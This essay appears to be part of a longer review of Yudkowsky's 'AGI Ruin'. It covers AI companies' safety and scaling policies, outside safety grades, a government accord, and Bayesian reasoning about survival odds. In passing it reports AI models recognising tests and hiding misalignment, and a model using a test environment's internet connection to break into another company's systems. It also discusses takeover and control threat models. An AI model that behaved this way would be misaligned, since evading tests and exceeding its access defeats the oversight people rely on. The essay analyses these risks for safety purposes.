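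Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to try to train a model that shares its developers' aims, with AI systems helping people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model like an employee the developers don't trust, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. The second defence improves on OpenAI's 2022 plan, which had little to offer if the AI helpers turned out to be misaligned.

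Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that AI will develop along roughly its present lines, and they see no reason why it should stop at the human level. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's abilities won't suddenly leap ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it. If so, developers could test their methods on each generation of models and find mistakes before the next.

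Progress could still be very fast under this assumption. Suppose AI has to improve in 12 steps before it could overpower its developers, and each step takes human researchers a month. The developers then have a year to find and fix problems. If AI makes research ten times faster, the steps are no bigger, but all 12 take less than six weeks. The developers would need AI to speed up their safety work as well, and they would have to trust the results.

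Soares rejects the assumption because he expects an AI's abilities to spread abruptly to areas far from its training. If he is right, tests on one generation will provide little evidence about the next. Shah and his colleagues describe their paper as an approach, and much of the research they call for has not been done.

### When a company would stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, focuses more on dangerous abilities than on alignment. OpenAI tracks whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI says it will halt development at that level until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

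That is a real stopping rule, but OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to prevent this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

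It explains that the danger depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
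- Every competitor with a comparable model can already make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for changing the policy and the one the pessimists expect. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to. The first promise also lets Anthropic end a delay over a model that is too dangerous once a competitor catches up, even if the model is no safer.

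Both promises also depend on a threshold that Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or to a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Suppose computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold combined improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in July that AI could do much of the research without crossing the threshold, if progress from other sources had slowed enough to keep the overall rate steady.

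People disagreed about whether the new policy was an improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it was better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow. Both can be right, because a promise that Anthropic was going to break was a poor safeguard, but without it outsiders have less to hold the company to.

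Anthropic slowed down in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. So a company can stop for a while even in a close race, though Anthropic did so voluntarily and can resume when it chooses.

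### What the risk reports argue

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the report's assessment is good enough. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must also approve. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers models past the research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

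Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer than a list of safety measures to the kind of argument Yudkowsky wanted, because a critic can look for the step that fails. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely and broadly misaligned without anyone knowing. Its reasons for the second claim include its experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, and direct tests of the models' alignment.

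Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it one time in 125. But if the model can recognise all three as tests and behave well during them, the chance that they all miss it could be close to one in five.

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Soares raised much the same possibility in 2022, but Anthropic found this hole in its own argument, as item 43 says people in a surviving world would do. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is of limited use for judging whether Claude is hiding something.

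Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to develop an internal method of finding weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October. Published deadlines evidently can help get work done, but this goal concerned people misusing AI, and Anthropic could compare the results of the two methods. Nobody can yet make such a comparison for the alignment of a superhuman AI.

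### Plans for short timelines

Some researchers have written plans for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, published *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. He argued that if an AI could replace a top AI researcher by 2027, developers would need at a minimum to prevent anyone from stealing the model and to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not secretly working against them.

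Hobbhahn wanted developers to rely first on precautions that need no scientific breakthrough, such as keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring models closely, and limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. Google's accident with Gemini shows how easily developers can make a model's written reasoning less honest. More ambitious research would continue at the same time. Hobbhahn's plan mostly covers the period before AI far exceeds human ability. After that, the AI systems doing research under the plan's controls would have to help find a better method.

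In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which gives a plan for each of four levels of political will. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement and spend about a decade developing AI carefully. In Plan B, the American government is willing to use up a lead of a year or more. In Plan C, only the leading company cares enough to use its lead of a few months for safety. Plan D is for a small group of worried employees at a company that mostly isn't interested.

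Greenblatt thinks the danger grows considerably with each step from Plan A to Plan D. Much of the work is similar in all four plans, but each leaves less time for it than the one before. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead resembles Plan C, but its policy does not promise to delay if it loses that lead. Greenblatt's plans also show why it isn't enough to ask whether a plan exists, since a government could have a good but unused Plan A while a dozen people at a company struggled to carry out Plan D.

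| Plan | Written and public | Covers AI more capable than people | What would stop development | Main gap its authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment, 2023 | Yes, in outline | Yes, this was its purpose | No stated condition | No known way to control a superintelligent AI |
| Google DeepMind's approach, 2025 | Yes | Mainly AI at the level of top human experts | None in this paper; the company has a separate framework | Much of the research remains to be done |
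| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Yes | Partly, through its rules on AI that speeds up AI research | A model at the Critical level | No specified safeguards for that level |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Yes, though it can leave details out of its risk reports | Partly, through its threshold for automated research | A dangerous model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful | It won't follow its industry recommendations alone |
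| Hobbhahn's plan, 2025 | Yes | Mainly the first AI that can replace top researchers | No fixed condition | Later systems need methods nobody has yet |
| Greenblatt's plans, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with help from earlier AI | Depends on political will | The safest plan needs will that may not exist |

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence came from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

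The category closest to Yudkowsky's complaint is existential safety, which has four indicators. All nine companies did badly:

| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in this category in the December 2025 edition. The institute said then that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). Seven months later, the best grade was only slightly higher.

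The reviewers in 2026 acknowledged some constructive work but called it "entirely inadequate". They doubted that companies could depend on reading models' internal workings or written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A company that catches a model plotting against it still has to decide what to do, since further training may only hide the plotting. This criticism applies to much of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hobbhahn propose.

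The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, complained that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

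These grades are informed opinions, and the institute that chose the reviewers wants AI companies to change. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company that publishes little tends to get lower grades than one that publishes a lot, even if they take the same precautions in private.

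Even so, the grades are useful evidence about item 42. Yudkowsky said that plans had visible holes, and his critics could answer that only he and his colleagues saw them. Seven reviewers, none of them from MIRI, gave the companies' best efforts a D+ or worse on average. That supports his judgement of the plans but counts against his view that hardly anybody else can judge them.

### What governments ask for

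On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee oversees all of this and makes sure the problems found are fixed.

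The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
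| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the safeguards must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

These are procedures for carrying out a plan, and they could be valuable. An auditor might have noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet before a model used the connection to break into another company's systems. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they are required to have standards to audit against, and they will write those standards themselves. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedure for checking alignment without knowing whether the procedure would work on a superhuman AI.

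The accord is also voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers includes a rule for when a company must stop.

Other parts of the American government's approach are still unfinished or secret. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the task force in charge of the accord commissioned a report in October on AI risks, including losing control of models. The White House also has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, but it keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, which is why Yudkowsky wants plans to be public.

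*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger bills before Congress that would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Such a law would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, at least among companies that operate in the United States. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as good evidence that a model is safe, and approval before release wouldn't by itself prevent a disaster during training or while a company used the model internally.

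GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have laws on advanced AI that draw on the companies' own safety frameworks. California's SB-53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework, which was previously voluntary, but lets them decide most of what it contains.

### Stopping as the plan

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of the developers' proposals would work even in theory, and that the plan should be to stop. They compare alignment research to alchemy. Alchemists worked hard and had many theories, but they didn't understand their materials well enough to know which theories were hopeless. Developers, they say, similarly grow an AI through training without understanding the result, then propose to control it with methods nobody can properly test beforehand.

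Yudkowsky and Soares give particular attention to the idea behind Superalignment, which is to have AI help with alignment research. OpenAI had conceded in 2022 that an AI able to do useful alignment research might already need aligning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI weak enough to be safe won't solve a problem that has defeated the best human researchers. They accept that weaker AI might help people understand what goes on inside a neural network, but don't think this would be enough.

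Developers are betting that AI will become useful for research before it becomes dangerous. The 2026 experiments provide some evidence for this, but AI did worst at open-ended research, which is the most important kind.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. Governments would gather the most advanced computer chips in places where inspectors can monitor them. Since nobody knows how much computing power is safe, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without supervision. Governments would also ban research into more efficient methods, because these let people build a stronger AI with the same chips. As a last resort, governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

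This plan is written, public and aimed at survival, and it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. It also has obvious weaknesses: the United States and China would have to agree, inspectors would have to find hidden chips, and the treaty would have to last until someone found a safe way to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these are ordinary political problems, and that countries can correct a weak treaty as long as nobody has built a superintelligent AI. They would have no such opportunity after a failure of alignment. Opponents could answer that no government will adopt the plan, so it can't save anyone.

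The developers' main reply is that plans improve through iteration. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. The policy's history is a fair test of this reply, because Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and explained the changes.

Some of Anthropic's changes show it learning from experience. In 2024 it began testing its models less often because it had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In April 2026 it gave its independent trust the power to request outside reviews. But the largest change was dropping its promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the reason Anthropic gave was what its competitors might do, rather than anything it had learned about making AI safe.

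Anthropic thinks the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. He and the pessimists still disagree about how long a slowdown should last and whether companies should keep building more powerful AI in the meantime. But they agree that no company's plan is enough while its competitors are free to ignore it.

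## Inferring the odds of survival from how the field behaves

In item 43 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats having a plan as a sign of how likely a world already is to survive, rather than as a way to improve its chances. He argues that surviving worlds have a plan, an early start and many able people looking for flaws in their own work, and that our world doesn't look like one of them.

Doctors reason like this when they infer a disease from a rash. They can do it because other doctors have counted how often people with and without the disease get the rash.

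### How much the conduct should count

Bayes' rule says how far a sign should change an opinion. Let S mean that the world survives and E mean the conduct Yudkowsky complains of. Then

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

P(S) is the chance of survival before considering how the field behaves, and P(E | S) is the chance of seeing that behavior if the world survives.

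Suppose the initial chance of survival is 50%. If the field behaves this badly in 30% of the worlds that survive and 90% of those that don't, seeing this behavior lowers the chance of survival to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If the field behaves this badly in 80% of the worlds that survive instead of 30%, the chance falls only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45), or about 47%.

Doomed worlds behave equally badly in both cases, so Yudkowsky has to show that surviving worlds are rarely careless, not just that doomed worlds would be. He describes surviving worlds vividly but doesn't say how many would not fit his description.

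The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the 30% and 90% figures, someone who began at 80% would end at 57%, and someone who began at 5% would end below 2%.

### Signs that share a cause

Counting each of the signs Yudkowsky mentions as separate evidence could make survival look too unlikely. Suppose there are four signs, each three times as common in doomed worlds as in surviving ones: no plan, few able people, a late start, and nobody looking for flaws in their own proposals. Starting from even odds, counting them separately gives survival odds of 1 to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or a chance of about 1%.

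That multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group of worlds, surviving and doomed, meaning that seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely. These four are plainly linked, since a field that started late will have attracted fewer people, and so will have fewer to write plans or criticise them.

In the extreme case, all four signs have one cause. Suppose 70% of surviving worlds take the danger of AI seriously, and 10% of doomed worlds do. Worlds that take it seriously show none of the four signs, and all other worlds show all four. Each sign then appears in 30% of surviving worlds and 90% of doomed ones, as before, but the four always appear together. Seeing the other three after the first adds no information, so the chance of survival stays at 25%.

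The real signs are probably partly correlated. Yudkowsky doesn't multiply their probabilities, but he appeals to surviving worlds in items 41, 42 and 43, so a reader can easily count three pieces of evidence against humanity's survival when there may be closer to one.

### Where the numbers would come from

Nobody has observed a collection of worlds that built AGI, so nobody can count how the survivors behaved. The best anyone can do is imagine some. Take 1,000 worlds, of which 100 handle AI well and 900 handle it badly, and fill in how many survive under two views of how hard alignment is:

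| | Alignment is very hard | Alignment is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run worlds that survive | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Badly run worlds that survive | 9 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Share of survivors that were badly run | 31% | 89% |
| Share of doomed worlds that were badly run | 92% | 95% |
| Chance of survival before seeing the conduct | 2.9% | 81% |
| Chance of survival after seeing bad conduct | 1% | 80% |

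The "very hard" column fits Yudkowsky's remark that many of the better worlds die anyway, and it produces roughly the 30% and 90% of the first example. But filling it in requires assuming that 9 of the 900 badly run worlds survive, which already sets the chance of survival for a world like ours. This version of the inference therefore only repeats an opinion about how hard alignment is, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

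One of the eight researchers in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* made much the same complaint, writing that "you basically have to disagree if you have lower p(doom)", meaning a lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and that there wasn't really an argument to respond to. The table shows why this is nearly right. If most worlds are badly run and most badly run worlds survive, a typical survivor is badly run. The exception is that someone who thinks worlds as careless as ours are rare could agree that we look nothing like a typical survivor and still expect us to survive.

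The team was divided over item 43, but its survey had reduced the item to the claim that too few people had noticed or understood the risks. Another respondent mostly agreed with that claim. The ratings therefore don't show how many of the eight accepted the inference.

How much the field's behaviour should change someone's estimate of the odds of survival also depends on what they already knew. A newcomer who assumed that experts handle such dangers carefully should become more worried on learning that they don't. Yudkowsky had watched the field for two decades, so his estimate already took its behaviour into account. If he lowered it again because of item 43, he would be counting the same facts twice.

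### Evidence from other ventures

The inference would be stronger if evidence that didn't depend on a view about alignment showed how surviving societies behave. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, looks to past successes. His impression is that most successful human ventures look, from close up, "like dumpster fires". His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in tests. He expects society to handle AI in the same way, with weak standards and reckless people even at the best companies. But flawed protections can still work, as when a bed net with holes keeps someone from getting malaria.

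If he is right, bad conduct is common among survivors and is therefore weak evidence about the odds of survival. But health workers who missed a case of smallpox could go back, whereas a failure on the first critical try allows no second attempt. We can also look back only on dangers that humanity survived, so even if they show how survivors behave, we have no cases of extinction to compare them with.

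Karnofsky gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field stops growing and has no surprising insights. He thinks roughly human-level AI might be easy to align. Aligned systems could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could do research or help persuade governments to act. He admits that others may find this vague and wishful. He was hopeful partly because the best models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little training that rewarded results. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, because companies now rely heavily on such training.

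Bensinger reasons from software projects in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Complex software normally goes wrong in dozens of ways that its makers didn't expect, and secure versions of a program lag far behind insecure ones. He therefore thinks people should be pessimistic about any new safety-critical software, even before considering what is special about AI. He also argues that many more paths lead to disaster than to a good outcome.

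Christiano answers in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there can also be many separate hopes. If survival requires five things to go right and each has an even chance, the chance of survival is 3%, but if any one of the five is enough, it is 97%. Bensinger's comparison with software is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show which case alignment resembles.

### "Death with Dignity" and dath ilan

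Yudkowsky was writing about surviving worlds two months before the list. On 1 April 2022 he posted an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", whose title presented dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy. The title was an April Fool's joke, but nearly all of the text was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with a little more dignity.

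He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one point. Starting from a 0.1% chance, one doubling brings it only to 0.2%, which hardly feels worth a career. Ten doublings bring it to about 51%. The measure gives the early steps the same credit as the later ones, although they barely change the percentage.

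In this essay, surviving worlds are mostly a guide to behaviour. Their people face the facts and are ready to use unexpected luck. Yudkowsky warns against adopting a scheme on the grounds that everyone is dead if it fails, and then living as if its assumptions were true. People who do this once tend to do it again, and three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true have less than a 1% chance of all being true. Christiano agrees, writing that even if alignment turns out to be easy, anyone who simply assumes so will probably guess wrong about what makes it easy.

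That advice may be good whether or not most survivors would have followed it. Item 43 depends on the stronger claim that survivors rarely behave as we do. Otherwise, a difference between their behaviour and ours is not evidence of doom.

A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that doom was very likely and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objected to the attitude of "dying with dignity". Its author found that attitude depressing and thought it would make them less effective. "Outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player.

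Dath ilan, the fictional world of the corrigibility trial, is a more careful civilisation than ours. People here can reasonably be ashamed of falling short of the standard it sets, but the story is not evidence of how often worlds that fall short survive, because its author decides what happens in it.

### Updating before the bad news

Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about probability in item 37, which describes young optimists who turn into cautious veterans. He says that people who suspect they are at the start of this story should "do the Bayesian thing" and adopt now the opinion they expect to hold later.

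Probability theory does contain a rule like this. Someone's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

An engineer thinks her design has an 80% chance of working, and she will test it tomorrow. If she thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, and would raise her estimate to 95% after a pass and lower it to 65% after a fail, her estimates are consistent. If she expects her estimate to fall below 80% whatever the result, her estimates are inconsistent, and she should lower her current one today.

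The rule applies to the average expected change, though, not the most likely one. Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 50% chance of working. She thinks there is a 90% chance that next year's work will lower her estimate to 45%, and a 10% chance that a breakthrough will raise it to 95%. The average is still 50%, so she can expect to become more pessimistic without being too optimistic now. Research often brings many small disappointments and an occasional success, so if most researchers grow more pessimistic, that doesn't by itself show that they began too optimistic.

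Adopting the later opinion in advance also makes sense only if that opinion comes from learning something. Some veterans are pessimistic because they know more, but others are pessimistic because they are tired or because their colleagues are gloomy.

Even when the rule applies, someone has to show that the bad news is coming. Yudkowsky's example is the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, whose organisers thought a selected group could make a significant advance in one summer. Among other things, they wanted machines to use language and solve problems then reserved for people. They underestimated the difficulty by decades, but machines now do both. Alignment researchers may not have decades to recover from a similar mistake.

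Bensinger's point about software supports the prediction better than one famous summer does, because missed deadlines and unexpected faults are so common. Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky's sense of how research goes rests on the history of science or on research experience. He points out that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and expected real AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. These errors don't refute the pattern in item 37, but they are a reason to want evidence for it beyond Yudkowsky's judgement.

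One DeepMind respondent mostly disagreed with item 37 because humanity seems quite risk-averse, citing drug regulators and overprotective parents. This is a fair reply to the survey's summary, which was about people in general, but a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, because regulators learned much of their caution from drugs that had already hurt people.

In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky put numbers on how much he discounts a scheme's apparent odds of success. A scheme that seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and he gave no chance to one that seemed to have a 40% chance. To justify so steep a discount, he would need to compare forecasts with results for many hard projects, and he offers no such comparison.

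### What conduct since 2022 should change

By the same formula, someone who would lower their estimate of the odds of survival on finding no plan must raise it on finding one. The field's conduct has changed in several ways since Yudkowsky described it in 2022.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, reported that OpenAI had about 7 people on its scalable alignment team out of roughly 400 staff. The essay blamed a shortage of good researchers, not bad intentions. By 2025, far more people than that worked on reverse engineering neural networks alone. Companies have published plans, Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own safety argument, and established scientists from other fields have taken alignment grants.

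The person who ran the DeepMind survey later wrote that the team was working on basically everything on its list of possible projects. She also felt somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because many more people had come to accept the risks. MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that it had also become relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI, but more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

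Other conduct got worse. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, and several companies weakened their promises to pause.

Some of the improvement is also poor evidence. Bensinger includes the world's failure to take AI seriously among his ten reasons for expecting ruin, and adds that people can change it. He treats this failure as a cause of the danger, so correcting it would make the world safer. But a company can also publish a plan because reviewers grade plans, which removes a sign of danger without removing the danger. Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of safety once everyone knows what conduct to expect in a world that survives.

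Even if the field behaves better, that may not be enough if AI improves faster. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter argued that Anthropic's reports justified less and less confidence in its models' alignment. The company's tests partly depend on models being unable to hide misalignment, and the models are getting better at hiding it.

### Christiano's estimates in 2022 and 2026

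Paul Christiano is the best-known critic of the 2022 list, and his estimates have risen. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at about 10%, under what he called a slightly narrow conception of it. In June 2022, in the comments under his reply to Yudkowsky, he put the risk of losing control through misaligned AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%" and thought extinction somewhat less likely.

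He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In November he began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He thought many people would quite likely die, but was not certain that everyone would.

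In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk over the next year alone. Christiano said it was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course.

The 20% estimate had no time limit and no assumption about the speed of development, while the coin-flip estimate covers three years and assumes the fastest development. As a rough comparison, though, going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of disaster by four.

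Yudkowsky could say that Christiano has become the veteran described in item 37, and should have expected his estimate to rise. A single rise doesn't prove that. Suppose Christiano had expected in 2022 to end up at either 50% or 5%, depending on events. If he gave 50% a one in three chance, 20% was the right estimate at the time, and outcomes that likely happen often. Three rising estimates in a row look more like a drift he could have predicted, but the first was for a narrower risk. We would need the records of many researchers to tell whether Yudkowsky's critics in the field have been too hopeful as a group.

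Christiano's reasons are also only partly about how the field behaves. He told Patel that the companies' security was too weak to keep others from stealing a powerful model, and that their methods of assessing risk were probably too immature to show when things began to go wrong. His other reason was the speed of AI progress, which would be alarming even in a well-run world.

Even odds are still far from the pessimists' near-certainty. Christiano also puts the risk lower if developers slow down or governments make them, although he told his Toronto audience that it would remain "exceptionally high". His estimate depends on what people do next, whereas the judgment of the world in item 43 is based on what they had failed to do by 2022.

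## The charge of arrogance and the appeal to civilizational inadequacy

When Yudkowsky complains that the world has left its survival to "one tired guy with health problems", he is also saying how much he matters. Many readers found the closing items arrogant, but they meant different things by it, and not all of those criticisms affect whether he is right.

One complaint is that Yudkowsky's tone is insulting. In item 42 he says most organisations have no plan "because I haven't taken the time to personally yell at them". A reader commented that the problem with his posts that year was that they were "actively insulting to the reader", not that they were pessimistic, and suggested that an editor take the insults out. An editor could do that without changing any claim about AI or the field, so the tone has no bearing on whether the claims are true, though it affects who listens to them.

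Another complaint is that he overrates his own importance. This bears on whether the list is correct, because he asserts that importance in item 41. If several other people could have written the list, item 41 is false, and would be false however politely he had put it. Readers would then also have less reason to trust claims that rest mainly on his judgement, such as his claim that every plan has holes he can spot at once. But the complaint needs evidence about what he and other people can do, because a claim can sound boastful and still be true.

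People also complain that he damages the field by silencing others. This complaint concerns the list's effects, but it is also relevant to item 41, where he treats other people's silence as evidence that they had nothing to say.

### Why people kept their disagreements private

A mathematics graduate student mentioned in the comments under Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he had kept his own list of disagreements private. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did. If so, he wrote, they needed to start talking, especially if they thought they had solutions.

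Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. When a respected leader publishes a long, angry post dismissing nearly everyone's work, the commenter argued, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the "noise" he complains of or have him think they are stupid. Apart from a few established figures like Christiano, most would decide to keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution.

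Yudkowsky found it odd that anyone so intimidated would write up a list of disagreements with him, and worried that the student had expected hostility from other people too. A newcomer replied that this happens when a leader "establishes a norm of condescending to inquirers", because others copy the leader. The newcomer had thought hard about Yudkowsky's arguments but would never post questions about them on LessWrong, which they thought had become more hostile since "Death with Dignity" appeared that April.

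Other readers were less troubled. One advised people to treat Yudkowsky as a source of claims to check, and to ignore what he might think of them personally. Someone answered that most people do care what he thinks, and that an idea that contradicted him had to be much better to get a hearing on LessWrong. Another reader trusted him more because of his bluntness, since he obviously wasn't trying to impress anyone. A self-described lurker guessed that most of the silence had ordinary causes. The student's own answer supports that guess, because the first reason he gave was the effort of writing a proper post.

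Even so, fear could make silence much weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher who has found serious problems publishes them 80% of the time, and a researcher who has found none never publishes. Silence is then five times as likely from the researcher who has found none (100% against 20%). If fear reduces the other researcher's chance of publishing to 20%, silence is only 1.25 times as likely from the one who has found none (100% against 80%), so it is almost no evidence of whether a researcher has found problems.

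The silence of a whole field is more informative than the silence of one researcher. If ten researchers had such findings and each had an 80% chance of keeping quiet, all ten would do so only about 11% of the time. But this assumes they decide independently, which they wouldn't if the same person had discouraged them all.

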